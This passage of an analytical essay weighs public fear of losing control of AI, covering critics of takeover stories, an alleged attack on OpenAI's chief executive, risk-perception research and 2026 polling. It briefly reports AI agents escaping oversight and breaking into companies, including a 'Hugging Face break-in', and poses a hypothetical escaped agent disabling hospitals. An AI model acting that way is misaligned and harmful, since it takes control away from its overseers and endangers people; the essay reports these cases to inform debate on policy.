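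Khlaaf's point holds despite most of this. Newton agrees that OpenAI is responsible for what its models did, but thinks this is compatible with the models not being fully under control. He is right, because carelessness is one of the most likely ways for people to lose control of a system. Khlaaf adds a warning about blame, since a reader who learns that "the AI went rogue" may not think to ask who failed to supervise it.

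Part of the complaint about profit is that frightened lawmakers will write rules only large firms can meet, since a company like Google can afford a compliance department and a start-up can't. The best evidence comes from lobbying over open models, which anyone can download and run, and which compete with the big laboratories' paid services. Platformer reports that Anthropic has lobbied for restrictions on open models and that OpenAI has reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company isn't seeking a ban on open models as a category. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, organised a letter defending open models days after the Hugging Face disclosure, and OpenAI also signed it. AI companies don't all have the same interest in restricting open models, and OpenAI's own interests seem mixed.

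OpenAI has fought mandatory outside audits, according to the legislator Alex Bores. A firm that wanted costly rules to keep out smaller rivals should have welcomed the audits. This counts against the idea that companies spread fear to get regulation, but not against Bender's simpler suspicion, since a company might well enjoy the attention that fear brings and still fight any law that follows.

Neither half of the complaint applies to the campaigners who want superintelligence banned, because a ban would prohibit what the leading companies are racing to build. Some critics point to ideology instead. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, whose 2024 article Bareis and colleagues cite, trace the fear of extinction to a family of movements they call TESCREAL. The acronym covers several movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions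 now. The history of these movements may explain why certain people took up the subject early, but neither that history nor the profit motive can show that those people are wrong.

### Harm done by alarm

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a lit Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco property of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI affidavit from three days later, alleges that the attacker was a man who had travelled from Texas. At around five o'clock the same man allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document. One part of the document was titled "Some more words on the matter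 of our ...". Another part advocated killing and listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

These are allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) notes that the 20-year-old defendant is presumed innocent, and prosecutors said they would treat the case as domestic terrorism only if the evidence showed that he meant to change policy or coerce officials. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer said at a July hearing that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

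After the attack on him, Altman acknowledged that criticism of AI comes from sincere concern but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", Local News Matters reported. Bareis and colleagues had already called for calmer language on other grounds, mainly that dramatic stories crowd out careful ones. Altman has reason to want quieter critics both because he was attacked and because many of them want to stop the company he runs.

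If the affidavit is accurate, the suspect had absorbed the extinction scenario and connected it with killing executives, but that doesn't establish that a warning caused the attack. Nobody has shown which warnings he read, or whether a man in a psychotic crisis would have found another cause. A single case also can't show how often alarm leads to violence, and a very large number of people have heard the same message and harmed no one.

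Campaigners' own theory gives them a good argument against violence. They hold that competitors would carry on if one company stopped, so attacking one executive would achieve nothing, even in the eyes of someone who expects everyone to die. They also offer lawful things to do, such as writing to a representative or pledging to march. But "everyone will die" is a much simpler message than "everyone will die unless a coalition of states agrees to verified limits on computing", and a frightened person may take in only the first part. Anyone who publishes the warning therefore has a reason to put the lawful remedy next to it.

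*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on an effective altruism forum, describes its writer being "freaked out" in 2022 by an essay in which Yudkowsky listed reasons to expect catastrophe. The argument seemed convincing but didn't feel real, and the writer did little about it. This is one person's memory, and it describes something closer to numbness than to panic. It suggests that the usual drawback of an alarming message may be that people put it out of their minds, which should trouble campaigners more than it troubles their critics.

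### Who changed their minds in 2026

The same forum writer was privately sceptical about extinction until the Hugging Face incident changed their mind. In Flourish's *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026), a blogger who had recently agreed with most points of view on AI wrote in September that AIs "are already out of control". The Peak collected reactions from better-known figures. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called the attack one of the year's most important events. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate it, judged it far more severe than any earlier misalignment incident on public record. Most of these people had been undecided or already worried, and none was a prominent critic of takeover stories.

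The critics who responded to the incident largely kept their views. Khlaaf treated it as confirmation of her existing view of OpenAI. *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an August essay in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, mocked the "breathless headlines". Neither denied that the break-in happened. No leading critic is known to have changed position because of it.

Before the summer, some critics had shifted on a different question, whether AI is capable. In spring 2026, Tech Policy Press' *Stochastic flocks and the critical problem of useful AI* urged fellow critics to stop denying what many users could see for themselves, that the products had become capable and could rewrite code until it worked. It maintained that the underlying concerns remained. The concession matters because critics could dismiss takeover outright while AI seemed feeble. Those who grant that agents are capable have to argue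 instead that the agents won't pursue dangerous aims, as Thorstad does, or that competent engineering would contain them, as Khlaaf does. Khlaaf's argument can be tested. If developers adopt the practices she describes and their agents still get out, negligence will no longer be a sufficient explanation.

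## The case for weighing public fear without following it

Regulators have to make rules before anyone knows whether competent engineering can keep AI agents contained. Many people already fear that it can't, and officials must decide how much that fear should count. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) describes a technocratic answer and a populist one, and he thinks both are too simple. A technocrat responds to a risk only to the extent that it is real, while a populist responds to public concern because the public is concerned.

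On the middle view, public fear is a good reason to investigate a danger. Officials can learn from it what people want to protect, but not how likely the danger is or which rule would reduce it. An official who took this view would treat a petition against superintelligence as evidence of what its signers think, and would look for other evidence about superintelligence itself.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

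The theory behind this view draws heavily on research into how people perceive nuclear power. In the 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked Americans to judge the risk of thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles to handguns. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power first, while experts in risk assessment ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. The lay respondents knew that nuclear power killed few people in an ordinary year, but they also considered other things, including how bad a disastrous year could be.

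Two groups of qualities explained much of how people judged these hazards. People dread a hazard if they can't control it, if it could kill many people at once, if they didn't choose the risk, or if others get the benefits. A hazard seems unfamiliar if it is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects, or poorly understood by science. When researchers repeated the work with US residents almost forty years later, the order of the risks had hardly changed and dread had more influence. Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that regulators need to understand these reactions, because well-intended policies may otherwise fail.

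Sudden loss of control scores high on both of Slovic's dimensions. It is uncontrolled by definition, it might kill everyone, and a few companies are imposing the risk on people who never agreed to it. It is also new, and even the developers can't fully explain what their models have learned. A gradual loss of control should frighten people less, because each step looks familiar and people take many of them willingly. If Slovic is right, the public will worry more about a machine revolt than about a slow handover to machines, even if both would end equally badly.

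The theory also helps explain why small accidents can matter so much. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody outright, but it did lasting damage to the industry because people took it as a sign that the experts didn't understand their own technology. Slovic thought such reactions could be reasonable. By the same logic, someone who became more afraid of AI after the Hugging Face break-in, which also killed nobody, may have been responding sensibly to what it revealed about the developers.

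*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) provides a rough check on how far dread drives opinion about AI. The researchers gave 1,100 members of the German public short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall appeal. "Can no longer be controlled by humans" ranked eighth for personal risk, behind misuse by criminals, surveillance of private life and AI that decides on hiring and dismissal. "Destroys humanity" ranked much lower, although it would have been near the top if dread alone drove the ratings. Respondents thought this outcome fairly unlikely, which may have lowered their risk ratings, but quick ratings of one-line statements can't show the reasons behind them.

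### Neglected odds or neglected values

Sunstein's main worry is that strong emotion makes people forget about probability. In the experiment he relies on most, participants said what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent, which is roughly what a careful gambler would pay. Other participants faced a short, painful electric shock instead, and their median answers were $7 at 1 per cent and $10 at 99 per cent, an increase of less than half for a shock that was 99 times as likely.

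Sunstein calls the result of his own experiment inconclusive. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times as large, the average offer was 173 per cent higher among students who read a plain description of the cancer, and 81 per cent higher among those who read a gruesome one. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

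Neglect of probability can also make people too calm. Sunstein cites a study in which 90 per cent of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. They treated a small risk as zero, though it adds up over a lifetime of trips. In the same way, someone might dismiss loss of control for years and then regard it as imminent after one vivid news story, without following the evidence closely in either case.

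In *The Laws of Fear*, an early draft essay, Sunstein (2001) concluded that sensible law follows statistical evidence rather than ordinary people. His practical advice is milder. He wants specialists to review proposed laws and agencies to have some protection from public panic, but he also counts fear as a real harm. People who are afraid to fly are worse off even if the plane is safe. He thinks the government should provide a cheap safeguard if it would calm people when information doesn't. By that reasoning, an inspectorate for AI laboratories could be worth having partly because it would reassure the public. It could also backfire, because people may take the existence of inspectors as proof of danger.

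Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that Sunstein mistakes values for errors. They argue that people form beliefs about risk that fit their picture of a good society, a tendency they call cultural cognition. Someone who distrusts large companies will more readily believe that AI companies could lose control of their products than someone who admires entrepreneurs. A regulator who replaces both opinions with a cost-benefit figure ignores the values behind their disagreement. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is a product of the limits of human reasoning, so it can't be an alternative to his explanation. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a real commitment to democracy forbids officials to dismiss popular views for that reason.

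Both sides are right about some of what worried people say. People who complain that "nobody asked me" are objecting to a lack of consent, and telling them the probability is low doesn't address that. Evidence can count against a fear like "the chatbot will wake up and hate us," because it is a claim about machines. Officials can't always separate objections about consent from factual claims, because people's values affect which facts they accept.

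### One budget and two AI risks

Suppose a health ministry can afford to reduce only one of two risks (all figures here are invented). The first is hospital software that recommends wrong drug doses, which kills about 100 patients a year. The second is an AI agent that escapes control and disables hospitals and power networks. This would kill 500,000 people, and the ministry's advisers put the chance of it at 1 in 10,000 a year.

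| | Dosing software | Escaped agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a given year | Practically certain | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 | 500,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 50 |
| Weight for dread and lack of consent | 1 | 3 |
| Weighted total | 100 | 150 |

A ministry that counts only expected deaths would fix the dosing software. It would guard against the escaped agent instead if it gave deaths that come all at once, from a risk nobody agreed to, more than twice the weight of other deaths. Expertise in AI gives nobody special authority to say whether the right weight is one or three, so it makes sense for public opinion to count here.

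The example also suggests a way to tell whether people are expressing their values or neglecting the odds. Suppose new evidence cuts the chance of an escape to one in a million. Expected deaths fall to 0.5 a year, or 1.5 with the extra weight, and the dosing software should come first on either method. People who still want the money spent on the agent are either using an enormous weight or ignoring the odds. Such weights do turn up in practice. In research that Sunstein cites, people reacted much more strongly to radiation from nuclear waste than to radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses. The difference was about as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold increase in risk, and few people would defend a weight of 4,000 if they saw it written down.

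But real advisers couldn't give the ministry a figure like 1 in 10,000. If some said one in a thousand and others one in a million, expected deaths would range from 0.5 to 500 a year, and it would hardly matter whether the public's weight was one or three. Sunstein's remedy therefore works for loss of control only if experts can narrow that range.

### How far experts can correct the public

AI experts tend to be calmer than the public. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 120 AI researchers and 400 registered US voters in October 2023. Respondents rated 18 scenarios, from biased hiring to human extinction, on how likely each was in the next decade or two and how much it would affect society. The voters gave higher ratings on both and wanted slower AI development. But the two groups broadly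 agreed that existential scenarios were less likely than economic or ethical ones and would do more damage.

That agreement is mildly reassuring because it suggests voters could tell a severe outcome from a likely one when a survey asked about each separately. It doesn't refute Sunstein, who worries about what people demand when nobody prompts them to think about the odds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say which group was wrong. They suggest that experts may play down dangers they are helping to create, and that vivid subjects such as terrorism may sway voters. The researchers who responded may also be unrepresentative, since fewer than 2 per cent of the 8,000 people emailed completed the survey.

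Brauner and colleagues also put their 71 statements to 119 academics, and loss of control produced one of the widest gaps between the academics and the public. On a scale from −100 (will not happen) to +100, the public's average for "can no longer be controlled by humans" was +18 and the academics' was −24. These scores are not probabilities, so they can't supply what is missing from the ministry's calculation. The academics were more pessimistic than the public about some other outcomes, giving +67 to AI favouring certain groups of people, against the public's +13, and +90 to misuse by criminals, against +68. A regulator who deferred to the academics would worry less about takeover and more about bias and crime, which is roughly what critics of takeover stories recommend.

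The academics also had different priorities. Perceived benefits counted about three times as much as perceived risks in their overall view of AI, but only about twice as much in the public's. This weighting is a value judgment rather than technical knowledge, so a regulator who adopts all of the experts' conclusions will also adopt their stronger emphasis on benefits.

Experts in AI do not always know AI safety research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, on how well they knew several ideas from the field. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe from AI.) Some 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence, the power-seeking argument that Thorstad criticises, or knew only the name. The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. Among those who knew scalable oversight,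 the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism, but his evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Worrying about takeover may also lead people to read about it, rather than the reverse. Participants' opinions barely changed after they read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology. About one in ten of those Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The most worried experts also knew slightly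 less about ordinary machine learning, so neither group is clearly qualified to judge the other's views.

All three surveys came before the incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed some experts' minds. Experts can still correct many specific mistakes by explaining what an agent did during a break-in, whether a safeguard would have stopped it, and why a machine needn't be conscious to be dangerous. But they don't agree on how likely a loss of control is, and their disagreement may even increase public alarm. In another experiment that Sunstein describes, people who received conflicting accounts of a danger gave more weight to the frightening one, whether it came from industry or government.

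### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

Sunstein makes an exception for dangers of this kind when nobody can assign them a probability. He accepts that it can then be reasonable to follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under that rule, attention to the worst case is not a mistake, so his argument for correcting public fear is weakest for loss of control, unless someone can show that the odds are tiny.

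The precautionary principle applies similar reasoning to policy. In the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version requires anyone who wants to do something risky to show first that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence comes close to this stronger version because it would last until scientists broadly agree that the technology can be safe.

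The main difficulty is that precautions carry risks too. Stopping AI research could cost the lives that a new drug would have saved, and a ban that only careful countries obeyed could leave the work to careless ones. Sunstein has argued in later work that the strong version of the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option, including the precaution itself. People tend not to notice this because they look at one danger at a time, usually the one they dread. Maximin has the same problem if the worst case is equally bad with or without the precaution, for example if AI might kill everyone but might also prevent a pandemic that would.

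Supporters of precaution can answer that the harms on each side are rarely equal, since a delayed drug still arrives but extinction is permanent. This is a strong reply, though it does not help patients who die waiting. It would also justify guarding against any disaster story, however far-fetched, unless the story first had to meet some standard of plausibility. Loss of control should meet a modest standard, because reviewers had rated the evidence "weakly plausible" even before agents began breaking into real companies. That still leaves the question of how much certain benefit to give up for protection against a danger of unknown size, which experts cannot settle on technical grounds.

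### What citizens' assemblies are meant to add

An opinion poll is a poor way to find out what people think about such a trade-off, because respondents answer in seconds and seldom see the downsides of each option. A citizens' assembly gives more time to a small group, chosen by lot to resemble the population. Members spend several days hearing and questioning witnesses and arguing with one another before they vote or write recommendations. Assemblies are one attempt to make regulation rational while respecting different worldviews, as Kahan and colleagues wanted, and to have governments respond to people's considered values rather than their blunders, as Sunstein wants.

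In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and a health research centre in Manchester commissioned two citizens' juries, smaller versions of a citizens' assembly. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors compared very accurate AI systems that couldn't explain their decisions with less accurate systems that could. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, they preferred accuracy. For screening job applicants and for decisions in criminal justice, they thought an explanation mattered as much as accuracy or more. A poll on whether AI should explain its decisions would probably have found a large majority in favour and missed this distinction. The regulator itself wrote the guidance on explaining AI decisions, drawing on the juries' conclusions.

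Loss of control would be a harder subject because members of an assembly on superintelligence would hear experts who disagree about the basic facts, whereas the jurors of 2019 could take each system's accuracy as given. Whoever chose the witnesses could tilt the result, so both camps would need to approve the list. The members would also end up better informed than the voters they were meant to resemble, and a minister who disliked their advice could ignore it without much fear of those voters. A government that wanted to take an assembly seriously could promise beforehand to respond publicly to each recommendation and explain any it rejected.

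## How many people worry, and how the question changes the answer

Officials who want to know how many people fear losing control of AI usually read polls, which take far less time than citizens' assemblies. American pollsters published several in the autumn of 2026, after that summer's break-ins and while some leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The headline numbers were high, but they measured different things. Other questions, put to much the same public, have produced far lower numbers.

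### The polls of September and October 2026

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll that the London firm Public First ran for Politico, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) gave more of its results. CBS News published its own poll in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation.

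| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September; US adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same poll | Which is the greater concern, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it? | Humans 52%, agents 33%, no harm (volunteered) 2%, no opinion 12% |
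| Politico, in The Express Tribune and Landymore | 13–15 September; 2,064 US adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% |
| CBS News | Published 18 September; Americans | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune | Published 8 October; US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
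| AP-NORC, in Fortune | Same poll | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | Extremely or very important, about 8 in 10 |

Public First did its interviews within days of a researcher's angry resignation from Anthropic and an essay in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged American developers to slow down together. Answers given so close to these events may not last. They also don't support Landymore's headline, because Public First asked people how large the risk was, not whether they were terrified.

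The polling company YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adults between 31 March and 2 April, letting them tick any words that described their reaction to advances in AI. Fifty-four per cent ticked "cautious" and 47 per cent "concerned", but only 23 per cent ticked "scared". Fear may have grown since then, but "concerned" seems to be a mild word that many people will accept without being frightened.

### What "concerned" and "likely" measure

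Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, restates the Quinnipiac result as 73 per cent believing "there is a risk" to humanity's survival. The question was about concern, though this is a natural way to read it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled 2,444 Americans in April 2023, pointed out that people can hear "how concerned are you" as asking how probable the event is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. A "very concerned" respondent may therefore still think extinction is unlikely.

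Quinnipiac's wording also makes agreement easy. It covers all future systems, sets no date, and requires only that they "could potentially" threaten survival. YouGov has used a blunter question since 2023, asking how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In each poll up to June 2025, between 36 and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned.

Wording may not explain the whole gap between those figures and 73 per cent. The polls were taken at different times, and Quinnipiac telephones people while YouGov uses an online panel. YouGov (2023) polled 1,989 adults that November, and 11 per cent chose none of the four levels of concern, most likely because they weren't sure. In Quinnipiac's poll, only about 2 per cent gave no answer. People who would have admitted online to having no view may have picked "somewhat concerned" on the phone.

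Questions about likelihood avoid some of this ambiguity, but the answers depend on the time frame. In April 2023 YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without a time limit, and 44 per cent said very or somewhat likely. In the same month Rethink Priorities found that 22 per cent thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9 per cent within ten. The two organisations used different answer scales, so the time frame can't explain all of the difference between 44 and 22 per cent. The 22 and 9 per cent figures, however, came from the same people using the same scale. Using the undated figure as the share of people who expect extinction soon would overstate that share several times over.

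The Politico question has a different weakness, which is that a person can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity and still think it probably won't. "Moderate risk" is also unclear, since one respondent may use it for a 1 per cent chance of extinction and another for a 30 per cent chance.

Even the way a poll describes AI can affect the result. Rethink Priorities notes that a Monmouth University poll in early 2023 described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9 per cent of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. In Rethink Priorities' own poll, which didn't use that phrase, 48 per cent expected more good than harm. The Monmouth description may have made people think of hostile machines, although the two polls also offered different answer options.

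### Why 73, 33 and 4 per cent need not conflict

In Quinnipiac's sample, 73% of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 33% worry more about autonomous agents than about people misusing AI. Since the two groups overlap by at most 33%, at least 40% are concerned about survival without naming agents as the greater worry.

Those 40 gave consistent answers. The survival question doesn't mention who would do the harm, so someone who fears that a terrorist will use AI to design a virus can also say they are concerned. Ruth, the imagined nurse who thought AI might escape control because hackers got hold of it, could answer "very concerned" to one question and "humans" to the other. Some people may also fear both dangers almost equally. A forced choice hides this, because a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

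The 4 per cent comes from the Rethink Priorities poll of April 2023, in which people picked the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 42 per cent, followed by climate change. Asteroid impact and a pandemic (8 per cent) also ranked above AI. Suppose a respondent gives nuclear war a 3 per cent chance of ending humanity and AI a 2 per cent chance. She may well say she is concerned about AI if a pollster asks about it alone, but in this poll she would pick nuclear war. If everyone gave the same odds, no one would pick AI, even if they all thought it a serious danger.

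The 4 per cent figure is also more than three years old, and a repeat might produce a much higher one. But the three figures can be consistent even if public opinion hasn't changed.

A regulator could use each figure for a different purpose. The 73 per cent suggests that few voters would object if officials studied the danger. The split between 52 and 33 per cent shows that rules covering only autonomous agents would miss what more people fear. The ranking matters most when officials must divide the same budget among AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

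### When AI has to compete with other worries

Asking voters for their top issues also makes them compare AI with other concerns, and AI ranked low before the summer. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. About 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named it as one of their top two issues.

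A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. So roughly 7 per cent of the people who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else. These figures are rough because of rounding, but expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to have had very little effect on whether voters put it in their top two.

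People who leave a danger out of their top two issues may still care about it. They may rank two other issues higher, or feel powerless against the danger. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing jobs, including his own. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

In the poll that *AISN #85* cited, 56 per cent of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, more than nine times the 6 per cent in The Argument's poll. Part of the increase may be real, given events between June and November. But the later question also combined AI with data centres, and people could call it a major factor without having to choose it over other issues.

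The AP-NORC result on human control has the same limitation, because people who rate goals one at a time can call all of them important. About as many people wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers, and most also thought it highly important to limit environmental harm and grow the economy. Almost nobody would oppose the phrase "under human control", and some respondents may have taken it to mean that a doctor should overrule a diagnostic program.

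When YouGov asked 2,177 adults about a longer list of worries in February and March 2026, 84 per cent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83 per cent about its effect on privacy, but only 41 per cent were concerned that a technology would end the human race. This last question covered all technologies, including nuclear weapons, so it should have found at least as much concern as a question about AI alone. Yet in June 2025, 43 per cent were concerned that AI would end the human race. Many people may be reacting to the idea of the end of the world, without much regard to its cause.

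Survey respondents don't share every worry they are asked about, though. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, measured Americans' concern about 16 AI issues in October 2025, and the possibility of AI systems suffering scored significantly lower than all the others.

Surveys can also let people answer in their own words. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports that two-thirds of the more than 10,000 Americans surveyed between April and August 2025 did not trust AI to be safe. Their main reasons were inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. The last reason may be as much a complaint about companies and governments as a fear of AI escaping human control.

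When Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans in 2023, 72 per cent said they worried only a little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. To check whether people were hiding a belief that might make them look irrational, Rethink Priorities also asked how many *other* Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18 per cent and the median 13, while 9 per cent said they thought so themselves. Some people may have kept quiet about their own belief, or they may just have overestimated how many others held it. Either way, there doesn't seem to be a large hidden majority unaware of its own size, which a campaign to create common knowledge would hope to find.

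### Who paid for the poll and who answered it

Campaign groups pay for polls partly to publicise the results, so it is worth reading their questions carefully. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) includes a question about whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, with weapons and the blackmail of users as examples. Some 63 per cent said yes, 17 per cent said no and 20 per cent were unsure. It is hard to deny that something *could* be used dangerously, and a yes might refer to misuse, to an AI system that blackmails people by itself, or both.

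The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, gives respondents more to read before they answer. One question in its June 2026 survey, AIPI (2026), first explains how government experts test whether advanced models can help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. This can help people who know nothing about the subject, but everyone's answers then show what they think after a briefing, and the dangers may still be on respondents' minds when they reach later questions.

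The answer options can affect the results more than the question's introduction does. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proved safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, only 30 per cent chose to stop work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 per cent chose to slow down.

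Sponsorship, however, is a poor guide to which number will be highest. A university produced the 73 per cent figure, while some of the lowest figures come from Rethink Priorities, which published its poll on an effective altruism forum, where many readers take extinction from AI seriously. That poll also provides a rough test of slanted wording. When told that other technology leaders disagreed with the 2023 call for a pause, 51 per cent of respondents supported one, compared with 58 to 61 per cent across three YouGov versions. But one of those versions also included a statement from the opposing side, and 60 per cent still supported a pause. Mentioning the opposing view seems to reduce support by ten points at most, and possibly not at all.

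How pollsters recruit their respondents can distort the results more. Roser excludes polls that draw on opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and cites one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent agreed. YouGov's panel is opt-in, though the company selects and weights its samples to match the population. A newspaper's poll of its own readers is less reliable still. California Insider found that 69 per cent of the readers who chose to answer its poll doubted that humans could keep control of increasingly advanced AI.

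Roser compares five surveys that recruited respondents at random, and in all of them more people were negative about AI than positive, so bad sampling does not explain the general unease. In Pew's survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle option. These figures do not measure how many people fear losing control of AI.

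### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed minds

To measure a trend, pollsters must ask the same question several times, and Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is one of the few on this subject that they have repeated. MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reported the late 2024 result, and YouGov (2025) published the next two.

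| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The first poll came just after the open letter calling for a pause had put the subject in the news. Concern then fell for a year and a half while AI systems became much more capable, so it was not simply following the technology. The polls of late 2024 and June 2025 each had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only when two such polls differ by nearly 6 points or more. The 10-point fall after April 2023 was therefore probably real, but the 6-point rise in the spring of 2025 is borderline. Any real rise came a year before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

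By September 2026, liberals had become more worried than conservatives, a difference the overall average doesn't show. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while among conservatives it fell from 45 to 44. The two dates are too far apart to show how much of the liberal increase came after July.

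Answers to broader questions hardly changed over the summer. In March 2026, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September, after the break-ins and the warnings, the figure was 53 per cent. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who think AI is advancing too fast at 63 per cent in February, and AP-NORC found 64 per cent in October. But Pew had let people answer "not sure", and 16 per cent did. Excluding them raises Pew's figure to 75 per cent, so the October figure may even represent a slight fall.

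Public opinion of AI had mostly worsened before the incidents, so they did not turn the public against it. They may have made some people more afraid of extinction in particular, and YouGov headlined its poll of 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But the break-ins, the resignation and Amodei's essay all came within about two months, and a poll taken afterwards cannot separate their effects.

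Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. OpenAI's disclosure came on 21 July, partway through the survey. Comparing people who answered before that date with similar people who answered after it might show how the first ten days of news affected opinion, though not the effect of the larger wave of news in September.

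### Differences by party, age and country

In 2023, fear of AI differed little by party, with Republicans slightly more worried than Democrats. Rethink Priorities estimated that 6 per cent of Republicans and 3 per cent of Democrats thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. By September 2026, Democrats were more worried. In a YouGov poll that month, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks from AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans.

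Democrats and Republicans may also have come to disagree more about how fast AI should develop. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. Different pollsters and answer options could explain some of this change. Voters may also have been taking cues from President Trump, who had played down the danger and opposed a slowdown.

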